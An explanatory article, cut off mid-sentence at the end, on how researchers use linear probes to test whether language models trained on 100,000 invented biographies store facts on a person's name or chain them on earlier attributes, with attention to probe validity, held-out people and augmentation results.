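# Probing whether language models store biography facts on a person's name or on earlier text

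## What is being asked, and how are the biography experiments set up?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It also picks up facts from the enormous body of writing it is trained on, and people now ask language models for birthdays, birthplaces and employers. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to learn how a model stores such facts about a person. They ask whether a fact is readable inside the network from the person's name alone, or only after the model has processed other text about the same person. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ran the central experiments in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then looked for the point in the text at which each fact becomes readable. They published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning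 in July 2024, and later papers have reused the data.

A model can learn the biography of Anya Briar Forger, one of the invented people, well enough to reproduce the sentence "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms" word for word in its proper place. The same model may still fail when asked where Anya Briar Forger works. Reproducing a training text, given the words that lead up to it, is memorization. Answering a question about a stored fact, in a form the model never saw for that person, is extraction. The experiments test whether a model that has memorized a fact can also extract it.

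Something similar happens in large commercial models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually supplied it when given the passage that precedes it in the source. They counted it as known only if the model also usually answered each of four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse (if the text names a band and then a club, say, the question gives the club and asks for the band). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without intermediate reasoning such models failed to recall 26–34% of them. Part of that gap comes from the strict standard for knowing a fact, because the reversed questions were harder for nearly all the models, while rewording a question made no significant difference. Calderon and colleagues also studied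 only the models' behaviour, since nobody outside the companies can inspect the weights or training data of the strongest models. Their method can therefore show that a fact is present and hard to reach, but not where in the network's processing of a text it turns up.

### Tokens, hidden states and training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while the name of a person or company may take several. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes a large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually follows at each position. It does this by reducing a penalty, which at position *t* is −log *p*(*w*ₜ₊₁),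 where *p*(*w*ₜ₊₁) is the probability the model gave to the true next token. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised set of text, such as questions with their answers.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) notes that during training the model always predicts from the true preceding text, never from its own earlier guesses. So when it reaches the place where Anya's employer belongs, the preceding text includes her name and her correct birth date, birth city, university and major. The penalty depends only on whether the prediction is good, not on which of those earlier words the model used to make it.

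The models in these experiments are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. That vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Layers exchange information between tokens through a step called attention, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the same textbook's chapter on transformers, first present in a simplified form:

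*a*ᵢ = Σ *α*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ, summed over all *j* ≤ *i*

Here *x*ⱼ is the vector of token *j* as it enters the layer, and *α*ᵢⱼ is its weight in the sum for token *i*. The sum stops at token *i*, so a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and earlier ones. Suppose a biography begins with Anya's full name, and her employer can already be read from the hidden state at the last token of the name. That information cannot have come from the sentence about Meta Platforms, which appears later, so the model must have produced it from its weights in response to the name.

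### Two ways to store an employer

An attribute (one fact about a person) is stored on the name if a simple classifier can read it from the model's hidden state once the model has processed the name, without any other biography text. For example, the classifier can read Anya's employer, Meta Platforms, from the hidden state right after "Anya Briar Forger". With chained storage, the classifier can read the attribute only after the model has also processed earlier biography text, such as other attributes. It can't read Anya's employer right after her name, but it can once the model has also processed her birthday, October 2, 1996, and her university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Allen-Zhu and Li call this "flawed logic" because it amounts to concluding that Anya works at Meta from her birthday and university.

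The chain works for reciting a biography because the birthday and university have always appeared by the time the employer comes up. But a question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains her name and none of her other attributes, so a model that relies on the chain has nothing to start it from. This is the suspected reason a model could recite a biography yet fail to answer questions about it. A model might also mix the two layouts, by storing birth dates on names and chaining the employers, or by storing an attribute on the name for some people and chaining it for others.

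### The invented biographies

When a model trained on web text correctly gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it is hard to tell whether it extracted the answer from a biography or memorized it from the same question in its training data. Jurafsky and Martin note that web text is likely to contain many ready-made pairs of questions and answers, for example in lists of frequently asked questions. The presence of test material in training data is called data contamination. Filtering does not reliably remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li observe that deleting every copy of a question could still leave a close variant, such as a French or ungrammatical version.

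They therefore made up the people. Their main dataset, bioS (S for synthetic), has 100,000 of them. A program draws each first name from a pool of 400, each middle name from another 400 and each last name from 1,000, discarding duplicate full names. It then gives each person six attributes and writes one sentence per attribute, using a template chosen from a set.

| Attribute | Possible values | Sentence templates |
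|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 (200 years × 12 months × 28 days) | 46 |
| Birth city | 200 | 49 |
| University | 300 | 49 |
| Major | 100 | 52 |
| Employer | 263 | 47 |
| Work city | set by the employer | 48 |

Anya's entry, in slightly different words, would run like this:

> Anya Briar Forger has her birthday on October 2, 1996. Her home town was Princeton, NJ. For college she chose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her subject was Communications. She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. Her desk was in Menlo Park, CA.

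Relation words are the words that introduce an attribute, such as "has her birthday on" or "her subject was". They vary from person to person because the program picks a template separately each time. In the basic version of the data, each person has only one entry, so Anya's employer always follows the same phrase. The six sentences also keep the same order for everyone, from birth date to work city, and the full name appears only at the start, with pronouns after that. Allen-Zhu and Li also built versions with augmentation, which use reworded or shuffled entries for a person, or entries that repeat the full name.

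The program draws the first five attributes independently of each other and of the name. For example, an October birthday doesn't make Meta Platforms a more likely employer, and a surname doesn't help predict a home town. So a model cannot work out Anya's employer from general patterns and has to store it as a fact about her.

Chained storage is possible even though the attributes are independent, because the earlier attributes together almost always identify the person. There are 67,200 birth dates and 200 birth cities, which makes more than 13 million combinations for only 100,000 people. The chance that anybody else shares both Anya's birth date and her birth city is under 1%. Adding the university and the major brings the number of combinations above 400 billion. A model could in principle ignore the name, identify the person from the earlier attributes, and still supply the right employer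 in practically every biography.

Work city is the only attribute that isn't chosen independently. The program sets it to the city of the employer's headquarters, so everyone at Meta works in Menlo Park. A model can get this attribute right by learning 263 companies and their cities, without attaching a city to any person. New York is home to 13.7% of the companies, so always guessing New York would be right about 13.7% of the time. This is the base rate, the accuracy that comes from always giving the most common answer. A later study, *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), also uses 100,000 people for pretraining but drops work city, on the grounds that attributes with overlapping pools of possible answers can produce conflicts. Birth city and work city overlap in this way because both are drawn from American cities. The dependence is useful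 for studying storage, though, because it provides one attribute that it makes sense for a model to attach to another attribute.

A pattern found only in the stiff template sentences might be an artefact of the templates, so Allen-Zhu and Li made a second dataset, bioR, for the same people. They gave the six attributes to a 30-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model, and prompted it for a biography of about 50 words, repeating the request until the result contained all six. The output reads much more like text from the web. One prompt described a management graduate called Nicole Kevin Pratt who worked for Procter & Gamble in Cincinnati. The generated biography added that she was a vice president with a husband and three children, and it mentioned her employer before her birth date. The order of the attributes in bioR therefore varies between people, and invented details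 separate them. Entries average 72 tokens, against 73 in bioS. In the basic version, each person again has one entry. A 2024 paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, used Llama 2 to generate 40 biographies per person.

BioS has since become a standard test bed. Another paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses it to compare neural network architectures by how many bits of biographical knowledge each one reliably stores. A high capacity score does not show where a fact becomes readable or whether the model could answer questions about the facts it stores.

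### The models and the held-out people

For bioS, Allen-Zhu and Li used the design of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 124 million parameters (weights). For bioR, they widened the hidden states to 1,280 numbers, which raised the total to 302 million parameters. They made one change to the original design, replacing GPT-2's labels for each token's absolute position in the text with rotary position embeddings, which let attention use the distance between two tokens. They also ran question-answering experiments on a Llama-style model of similar size, but did all the probing on the GPT-2 design.

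Training starts from random weights, so the biographies are the model's only source of information. The program joins the entries of randomly chosen people into sequences of 512 tokens, with a marker between entries. Other people's biographies may therefore precede Anya's name, but they carry no information about her because they were chosen at random. Pretraining makes about 540 passes over bioS and about 1,000 over bioR. By the end, the model predicts attribute tokens with well over 99% accuracy, so poor memorization would not explain a later failure to answer a question.

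Repeating the same text so many times is also the least realistic part of the design. An obscure person on the web may appear in a handful of documents, each worded differently and surrounded by text on other subjects, whereas Anya appears hundreds of times in identical words, in training data that contains only biographies. Experiments on bioS are useful for showing what a model can do after memorizing a text completely, but they can't show how often large models memorize text that thoroughly.

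To test extraction, the experimenters write six questions per person, one for each attribute, and divide the people in half. They train the model on every biography, but on the questions and answers for only one half, which teach it what a question looks like and what kind of answer to give. They then ask the model the questions about the other half, the held-out people, and count an answer only if it matches the correct one exactly.

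Suppose Anya is among the held-out people and the model correctly names Meta Platforms as her employer. The fact has to come from her biography. The training data contains no questions about her, in English or French, well formed or garbled, so the model cannot be repeating an answer. It also cannot have inferred the company from her name, since the two are independent, and a blind guess among 263 employers would be right less than once in 200 tries. The experimenters split the people the same way when they use linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read an attribute from the hidden states of a frozen model. They train each probe on half of the people and measure its accuracy on the other half.

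## How do the two probes work, and what can they show?

A linear probe takes the hidden state at one token and gives a score to every possible answer. For Anya's employer, the hidden state is a vector *h* of 768 numbers, and the probe is a table *W* with a row of 768 weights for each of 263 companies. The product *Wh* is a list of 263 scores, and the company with the highest score is the probe's answer. If such a simple probe gives the right company, the hidden state already contains the information in a form that takes very little further computation to extract. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li used two probes of this kind. Position-based probing (P-probing) reads the hidden states at several points in a complete biography entry. Query-based probing (Q-probing) reads the hidden state after a person's full name, with no other biography text.

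### Six points in a biography entry

In position-based probing the frozen model processes a whole entry, and the experimenters take the last-layer hidden state at six tokens. Each is the token just before an attribute makes its first appearance. Take Anya's entry again:

> Anya Briar Forger has her birthday **on** October 2, 1996. Her home town **was** Princeton, NJ. For college she chose **the** Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her subject **was** Communications. She had a professional role **at** Meta Platforms. Her desk was **in** Menlo Park, CA.

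The state at "on" reflects only her name and the words "has her birthday on", while the state at "at" also reflects her birth date, birth city, university and major.

At each of six positions, numbered 0 to 5 by how many attributes have already appeared, the probe predicts all the attributes still to come. This gives up to 6 × 6 = 36 accuracies. In the basic data, where the order never changes, only 21 of these are meaningful, because the others would involve predicting attributes already in the text, such as the birth date. In shuffled entries, any attribute can come last, so all 36 are meaningful.

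Comparing how accurately a probe predicts the employer at each position helps show how the model stores it. High accuracy at position 0 suggests that the model stores the employer on the name. If accuracy stays at the base rate through several attributes and then climbs, the model has stored the employer on earlier text. The last position, the "at" before Meta Platforms, is the least informative. The model's own output layer is also a linear map from that hidden state and almost always predicts the next token correctly, so a probe that failed there would be faulty.

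The 12 layers stay frozen, but Allen-Zhu and Li do train a small change to the embedding layer, the table that gives each token its starting vector before the first layer. They allow this because the task has changed: the model learned to predict the next token, and the probe may want an employer that is still forty tokens away. The table has 50,256 rows of 768 numbers, and a free rewrite of it would mean 38.6 million trainable numbers. A rank-2 change is far more restricted. The new vector for token *v* is

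*e*′ᵥ = *e*ᵥ + *a*ᵥ₁*b*₁ + *a*ᵥ₂*b*₂

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are two vectors of 768 numbers that all tokens share. Each token has only the two numbers *a*ᵥ₁ and *a*ᵥ₂ to itself. That makes 50,256 × 2 + 2 × 768 = 102,048 trainable numbers. Since the altered vectors still have to pass through 12 non-linear layers on their way to the classifier, Allen-Zhu and Li call their probes "nearly linear".

Each attribute has its own embedding change and classifier, which are shared across all six positions. A normalization step rescales the hidden state just before the classifier.

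### What the probe has to predict

The probe predicts either a whole attribute, such as one of the 300 universities, or only the first token of its name. For birth dates, Allen-Zhu and Li use only the first token, which is the month, because there are more possible dates than people to train on. The other five attributes each have both versions, which makes 11 prediction tasks in total.

The base rates differ greatly between the two versions. Allen-Zhu and Li report the first-token figures below. The whole-attribute figures follow from the number of equally likely values, except for work city, where the base rate is New York's share of the companies.

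| Attribute | Base rate, first token | Base rate, whole attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 8.3% (month) | no probe |
| Birth city | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| University | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Major | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Employer | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Work city | 14.8% | 13.7% |

The university figure is so high because many of the names begin alike, such as those of the University of California campuses. About 111 of the 300 names (37%) share a first token. A first-token accuracy of 38% would therefore be barely above the base rate for universities, but about 25 times the base rate for employers.

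The whole-attribute probe can fail even when the model can recite the fact, because the hidden state may not yet contain the full name. Just before "University of California, Berkeley", a model reciting the entry only has to predict the next token and can determine the campus later. Consistent with this, whole-university accuracy falls short of 100% even at the last position before the university, in models that recite the entry without trouble. Allen-Zhu and Li give first-token accuracies for their main position-based results and put the whole-attribute ones in an appendix.

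### The name without the entry

The earliest reading in position-based probing comes after both the name and some relation words, and for the first attribute in an entry, those words indicate which attribute is being probed. If a probe can read Anya's birth month at the end of "Anya Briar Forger has her birthday on", the model may have produced it from her name alone, or it may have needed the phrase as well. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that accuracy for the birth date could rise once the model had processed words such as "was born on", though they give no figures. They also raise the possibility that some knowledge is stored in stock phrases like "received mentorship and guidance".

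Query-based probing removes the entry. The input is a start token, the person's full name and an end token, and the probe reads the last layer at the end token. The 11 prediction tasks are the same, and again each has its own classifier and its own embedding change. The change is now of rank 16, so every token has 16 numbers of its own and there are 16 shared vectors, which makes 50,256 × 16 + 16 × 768 = 816,384 trainable numbers. (For the models trained on bioR, the rank is 32.)

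The larger change is there because the input differs from the pretraining data, in which a name was always followed by the rest of a sentence rather than an end token. The mismatch is greater if the end token is also the marker that separates entries in the training data. The text after that marker is the biography of another, randomly chosen person, so carrying information about Anya to the marker would not have helped the model predict what came next.

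This arrangement also weakens the claim that the probe sees the name alone. The end token is part of every input, and training the probe can adjust that token's vector so that it prompts the frozen layers for employers, as the words "worked at" would. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, used this effect deliberately. They placed five trainable vectors after a subject's name and trained them to draw as many facts as possible from a frozen language model, BERT. On a standard test of factual knowledge, BERT got 47.6% of the answers right with these vectors, against 31.1% with prompts written by people.

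So high accuracy on the query-based probe means that one small adjustment, the same for everyone, is enough to extract an attribute from a name. It doesn't quite prove that the attribute was already linearly readable in the unadjusted hidden state. Running the probe with no embedding change would distinguish these two possibilities, but Allen-Zhu and Li report comparisons only with larger changes.

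### Could the probe have learned the facts itself?

A classifier for 263 employers has 768 × 263 = 201,984 weights. The rank-16 embedding change brings the query-based probe for employers to just over a million trainable parameters. It trains for 30,000 steps of 200 names each, so each of the 50,000 people in the training half appears about 120 times. Such a probe might memorize who works where.

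By a rough calculation, the query-based probe might be able to memorize the employer of everyone in the training half. Identifying one employer out of 263 takes about 8 bits, so the employers of the 50,000 people in that half take roughly 402,000 bits. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, measured how much a transformer can memorize when its inner layers stay frozen at random values and only the input and output embeddings are trained. On a random table that maps each pair of integers to a third integer, it stored 0.41 bits per trainable number, compared with 2.88 for a fully trained transformer. At 0.41 bits per trainable number, the query-based probe could store about 418,000 bits, just enough for all the employers. The position-based probe, with 304,032 trainable numbers, could store about a third of them.

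Those figures are probably too high. The names are drawn from only 1,800 words, so most of the embedding change applies to tokens that never occur in a name. Zhong and Andreas also used a much smaller network, with two layers and a width of 128. Still, the parameter count alone can't rule out that the probe learned the facts itself, and its accuracy on the people it trained on wouldn't show that the language model stores them.

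Its accuracy on the held-out people is another matter. Since employers are independent of names and of one another, for a held-out person

*P*(employer = *c* | name, all the training labels) = *P*(employer = *c*) = 1/263

The training half includes about 125 people called Anya. If, by chance, unusually many of them work at Meta, the probe may learn to predict "Meta" for a held-out Anya, but that guess is no better than any other. A bigger probe would learn more such coincidences without becoming more accurate on held-out people. Any accuracy above the base rate has to come from the frozen model, the only component that processed the held-out people's biographies. Even a small excess is meaningful, because with 50,000 people the chance variation around a base rate of 1.5% is about 0.05 percentage points.

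The argument fails for work city, because employer determines work city for the held-out people too. A probe can therefore learn the 263 pairs of company and city from one half and apply them to the other. It may be able to do this even before the employer appears, since the model's hidden state just before the employer already contains its prediction of the company. This is probably why the work city is readable 69% of the time at that point in the basic data.

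For all the other attributes, what the probes can show depends on whether they were tested on people they did not train on. Allen-Zhu and Li say explicitly that they did this for their questions and answers, but they mention it only in passing for the probes. In an appendix, they explain that they skip full birth dates because the possible dates outnumber *N*/2, "the number of training individuals". *N* is 100,000, so the probes trained on half the people. The results are also consistent with this. For several attributes in the basic data, the reported accuracies are near the base rate, and a probe with a million trainable parameters would be unlikely to stay that low on its own training examples.

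### Control tasks, and why the biographies need them less

Researchers have long suspected that a probe may learn its task instead of reading information from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the best-known test for this. Hewitt and Liang first trained a probe on ELMo, an early language model, to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Then they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe again on these labels. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's part-of-speech accuracy minus its control-task accuracy.

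| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good by accuracy, but the second could have got most of its score by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and was then the usual way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help. Using very small hidden layers, less training data or stronger penalties on large weights did help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe.

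Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can solve a control task only for words that were in its training data. In the biography experiments, the probe's training data didn't include any held-out person's full name, and the labels are already random. A separate control task would be redundant, since its accuracy on the held-out people would be the base rate. The selectivity of each probe is therefore its accuracy minus the corresponding base rate in the table above.

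Other researchers disputed what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proposes keeping the labels and degrading the hidden states instead, for example by removing all context. Processing can only lose information, so the drop measures how much information the full hidden states add. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two controls are equivalent as long as both are random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy fell substantially when a randomly initialized model replaced the trained one, so the score depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states, which takes into account how much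 effort the probe needs.

Little of this debate applies to the biography probes, because randomizing the labels or replacing the trained network with an untrained one lowers their accuracy on held-out people to the base rate.

Researchers who probe for real facts don't have this protection, even if they test on subjects that weren't used in training. Zhong and colleagues fitted a word-counting classifier to about a thousand facts per relation, with no language model involved, and tested it on different subjects. It got 24.6% right overall and 62% right for product manufacturers, because a product's name often includes its manufacturer, as in "Chevrolet Impala". Their trained prompts could even get correct answers from a network with random weights, which stores no facts. People's names have similar regularities, since someone with an Italian-sounding name is more likely than most to come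 from Rome.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes a related objection to studies that find maps and timelines inside language models. Barenholtz used fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near each other, to predict the coordinates of about 40,000 places and the years in which about 37,500 historical figures died. The vectors accounted for 42–59% of the variation. Probes on a large language model reach about 90%, so the model adds something, but much of what the probes detect is available without the model. In the biographies, "Anya" occurs with every employer at close to the same rate, so probes have no such association to exploit.

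The broadest objection is that a linear probe can read almost anything from a rich enough network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) work mainly on vision models, but they begin with a simulation in which they passed points with two coordinates through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly. The probe succeeds because the coordinates are a smooth function of the input, so what it learns from some points carries over to their neighbours. A randomly drawn employer isn't a smooth function of a name, and other people's names and employers give no clue to it. Kutluozen and colleagues also ask whether a property dominates the network's representation or takes up only a small part of it. The biography probes don't settle this, but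 a small part might be enough to answer a question about Anya's employer.

Independent attributes thus buy a lot of certainty, at the price of being invented. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, show what a careful probe of real models looks like. They studied 11 models and 70 real relations, such as the continent on which a place lies. Their probe reads the last token of the subject's name, with no change to the embeddings. It first compresses the hidden state to 16 numbers, so for a relation with ten possible answers it has only 170 trainable numbers. It picks the layer on one set of subjects and is scored on others, and the result is the accuracy minus that of always giving the most common answer. This deals with memorization and with lopsided answers. It does less about names that give the answer away, since the subjects are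 real places and people. (Their main result is about whether readable facts support further learning.)

### What a failed probe leaves open

If the probe can't find Anya's employer after her name, the model may still represent it. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative result as weak evidence of absence, because it concerns one linear reading at one place in the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, notes that researchers have often drawn the stronger conclusion from low accuracy that a model doesn't represent the property, or doesn't represent it in a usable way.

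Both biography probes read the last layer, which may not be the best one to probe because the hidden state there is used to predict the next token. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of five real language models at the last token of a subject's name. Attributes were most readable about 50–80% of the way through the network. In a second test on Wikipedia facts, accuracy peaked at around 75% of the depth and dipped slightly at the final layer. If the 12-layer biography models behave the same way, probing around the ninth layer would work best, and the published accuracies are a little too low. But a slight dip could hardly bring a probe's accuracy on employers down to the base rate if the employer was readable at an earlier layer. Each layer adds its output to what it received, so it doesn't normally erase what earlier layers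 added.

The information might also be there in a form that no linear classifier can read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work from 2021 in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, in several languages. Researchers usually avoid such probes because they memorize too easily, as the second row of Hewitt and Liang's results shows. That concern doesn't apply with held-out people and independent attributes, so one could attach a large non-linear network to the hidden state after Anya's name and trust any success it had.

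Allen-Zhu and Li partly addressed this by giving their probes more freedom. They raised the rank of the embedding change from 2 to 4 in position-based probing, and from 16 to 64 (32 to 128 for bioR) in query-based probing, but the smaller ranks proved sufficient. They also tried low-rank changes to the attention layers, in the query and value matrices that govern which tokens a token draws on and what it takes from them. This did not significantly increase accuracy, though they don't report the numbers. Because all these changes act through the network's non-linear layers, they can detect some of what a non-linear probe would. The probes therefore had several chances to find an employer that was present but awkwardly encoded. The attention figures would still be useful, since they bear directly on the negative results.

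A probe may also score poorly because it was trained badly. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists choices that can change a probe's accuracy, including the optimizer, the penalty on large weights, when training stops and how the data are split. This is less of a worry here than it would be with a single model, because Allen-Zhu and Li used one recipe for all the bioS models. On the models with the most augmentation, probes trained this way recover nearly every attribute at the first position. If the same recipe fails on another model of the same size and design, the cause is more likely to be the model than the probe's training.

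Even a sound negative result doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. The model recites Anya's entry correctly, so her employer is certainly stored somewhere in its weights, and the open question is what it takes to retrieve it. Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrated that a probe can miss a fact the model has learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to memorize random facts about 4,096 subjects, up to 16 for each. In one version they froze the subjects' starting vectors at random values. Given enough dimensions, the model still learned every fact, but a linear readout from those vectors did no better than chance, because the facts were stored in the layers above. The biography probes are applied after all 12 layers have processed the name, so they would detect a fact that those layers supply in response to the name alone, but they could miss one that the layers supply only once the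 text has said which attribute is wanted.

### Readable does not mean used

Even a successful probe can find information that the model never uses for its predictions. Belinkov describes this as a disconnect that arises because the experimenter trains the probe separately, after the model has been trained. He cites experiments in which probes detected a property that did not help with the task the model had learned.

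Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires changing that information and observing the effect. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in their small model by altering a hidden state just enough to swap one attribute of a subject for another. The answer to the matching question mostly changed accordingly, while answers about other attributes mostly stayed the same. Allen-Zhu and Li report no such intervention on the biography models. Their evidence that storage on the name matters to the model's behaviour is a correlation, across differently trained models, between query-based accuracy and answer accuracy after fine-tuning.

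## How do paraphrasing, shuffling and repeated names change where attributes are found?

In a model trained on one fixed entry per person, a probe finds almost nothing about a person's employer until the model is about to state it. Allen-Zhu and Li used a probe to predict the first token of each person's employer at successive points in the entry. Its accuracy was 1.2% just before the birth city, 1.3% just before the university and 2.4% just before the major, compared with a base rate of 1.5%. At the word "at" just before the employer, accuracy was 99.5%.

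Probe accuracy jumps in the same way for the other attributes. Birth city goes from 5.9% to 100% within a sentence, major from 5.4% to 99.9%, and university from 37.1% to 99.2%, with a base rate of 37.0%. At the first position, a probe can read only the birth month, at 100%, because the birth date comes next.

### Why fixed text permits a chain

Anya's birth date and birth city together identify her about as well as her name does. A model that predicts "Meta" from "October 2, 1996" and "Princeton" therefore has no higher training loss than one that predicts it from "Anya Briar Forger".

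Once the model can predict an attribute by one route, the other has little chance to develop. Training corrects the model's score for "Meta" in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. At *p* = 0.999, the correction is about a thousandth of what it was at the start. The model also wouldn't naturally learn to use the name first, because it has to combine the parts of a name before it can identify anyone. About 250 of the people have the first name Anya, and about 100 have the surname Forger.

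In the basic data, the wording is also a clue, because Anya's birth date always follows the same one of 46 possible phrases. This may matter most for the birth city, which has only one attribute before it. The 100,000 people have only about 52,000 different birth dates, so a model using only the date could get at most about 52% of the birth cities right. The model gets nearly all of them right, so it must also use the name, the wording or both. Yet the birth city was hardly readable one sentence earlier, when the model had already processed the name. The model may well use the name only in combination with later text, but position-based probing can't distinguish this from ignoring the name altogether.

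The flat line and sudden jump show that the model retrieves the employer late, but not whether it does so from the name or the earlier text. Just before the university, the model has processed enough to identify nearly everyone, yet the probe finds the employer only 1.3% of the time. If the earlier attributes lead to the employer, they don't do so as soon as they appear. That doesn't rule them out, because whichever clue the model uses, it gains nothing by working out the employer before it is about to state it.

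Something similar happens when researchers edit a large trained model by changing its weights so that it reproduces a passage of new facts. The edited model can often recite the passage but not answer questions about single facts in it, especially those near the end. In *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss (the penalty for poor predictions) on such passages before any editing, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The loss fell towards the end of the passage, although all the facts were meant to be new to the model. It fell the same way when they shuffled the sentences, so the late sentences were not simply easier. They conclude that the earlier text makes a later fact look plausible, which lowers the loss before the model has learned the fact.

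Unlike the biographies, an ordinary passage contains related facts, so earlier ones help a model guess later ones from the start. Anya's attributes are independent, so her birthday doesn't help a model predict her employer until it has memorized both. The remedy is similar, though. Wu and colleagues randomly shift the positions that attention assigns to the earlier text during editing, which makes that text a less reliable clue. Recall of single facts improved with all five editing methods they tried.

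### Rewording, shuffling and repeating the name

Allen-Zhu and Li made the earlier text less dependable by changing the biographies themselves. In the versions they call multi2 and multi5, each person has two or five entries with freshly drawn sentence templates, always in the same order. In permute1, permute2 and permute5, the sentences keep their wording, and the program shuffles them once, twice or five times to make that number of entries. The fullname version replaces every pronoun with the person's full name. (They also tried translating entries into French, which helped the model answer questions later.)

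Training is equally long in every case, so these versions don't give the model more training. With five entries per person, each entry appears about 108 times, while a single entry appears 540 times.

The table gives first-token accuracy, in percent, at the first probed position, where the model has processed only the name and the first relation words. When the order is fixed, the birth date always comes next, so its 100% accuracy doesn't measure the effect of augmentation. The table omits work city because it depends on the employer.

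| Training entries | Birth month | Birth city | University | Major | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 8.3 | 2.5 | 37.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| multi2 | 100 (next) | 70.7 | 47.8 | 18.9 | 3.0 |
| multi5 | 100 (next) | 44.6 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 5.5 |
| multi2 + fullname | 100 (next) | 100 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| multi5 + fullname | 100 (next) | 100 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| permute2 | 87.7 | 52.1 | 65.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
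| permute5 | 96.1 | 58.0 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 97.0 |
| permute2 + fullname | 81.5 | 57.7 | 69.7 | 65.3 | 91.9 |
| permute5 + fullname | 88.8 | 63.5 | 76.8 | 70.4 | 98.0 |
| multi2 + permute | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 93.3 |
| multi5 + permute | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |

Rewording alone greatly changes where the birth city is found but barely changes where the employer is found. A likely reason is that the two differ in how much other text identifies the person. Apart from the name, only the birth date precedes the birth city, and it identifies people poorly. The wording also becomes harder to use as a clue, because the model would have to learn two or five phrasings per person instead of one, so the name is the main clue left. The employer follows four attributes, and paraphrasing changes neither those attributes nor their order, so they can still identify the person.

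The reworded versions also contain the clearest sign in the results of a chain, in which earlier attributes help the model recall later ones. With multi2, accuracy for the employer rises from 3.0% to 3.8%, 8.4% and 34.6% as the text gives the birth date, birth city and university, then reaches 99.3% at the employer's own position. With multi5, accuracy for the major rises from 42.0% to 60.1% to 76.1% before its own position. The relation words at these earlier positions introduce other attributes, so they are unlikely to trigger recall of the employer or the major. The attributes already in the text are a more plausible source.

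Repeating the full name in each sentence of an otherwise unchanged entry changes how often a probe finds the employer at each point. It succeeds 53.1% of the time just before the birth city, 52.5% just before the university and 55.5% just before the major. Processing more attributes makes almost no difference, so what the probe reads there probably comes from the person's name, though it works for only about half the people. Full names plausibly help because each sentence now contains the name that identifies the person. For example, the words before "Meta Platforms" are "Anya Briar Forger had a professional role at", and her full name also begins the sentences about her university and home town.

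When entries repeat the person's full name and have one extra rewording, a probe can read five of the six attributes at the first position with at least 99.6% accuracy, even if the facts always appear in the same order. The exception is work city, at 66.2%, which the model can still get from the employer. So shuffling isn't necessary for the model to store attributes on the name.

### How much of a shuffled entry's score is adjacency?

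The scores for shuffled entries need a correction before they can be compared with the others. With permute1, each person has one entry, and the order of the facts differs from person to person. The birth city comes first for one person in six, and for those people the model is about to state it at the first position. A probe there finds the birth city 19.2% of the time, against 5.9% in the basic data, but this increase does not by itself show that the model has begun to store the city on the name.

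Suppose a probe can read the birth city only when it comes next, and otherwise has to guess. After *i* attributes, the birth city is equally likely to be any of the 6 − *i* that remain, so the expected accuracy is

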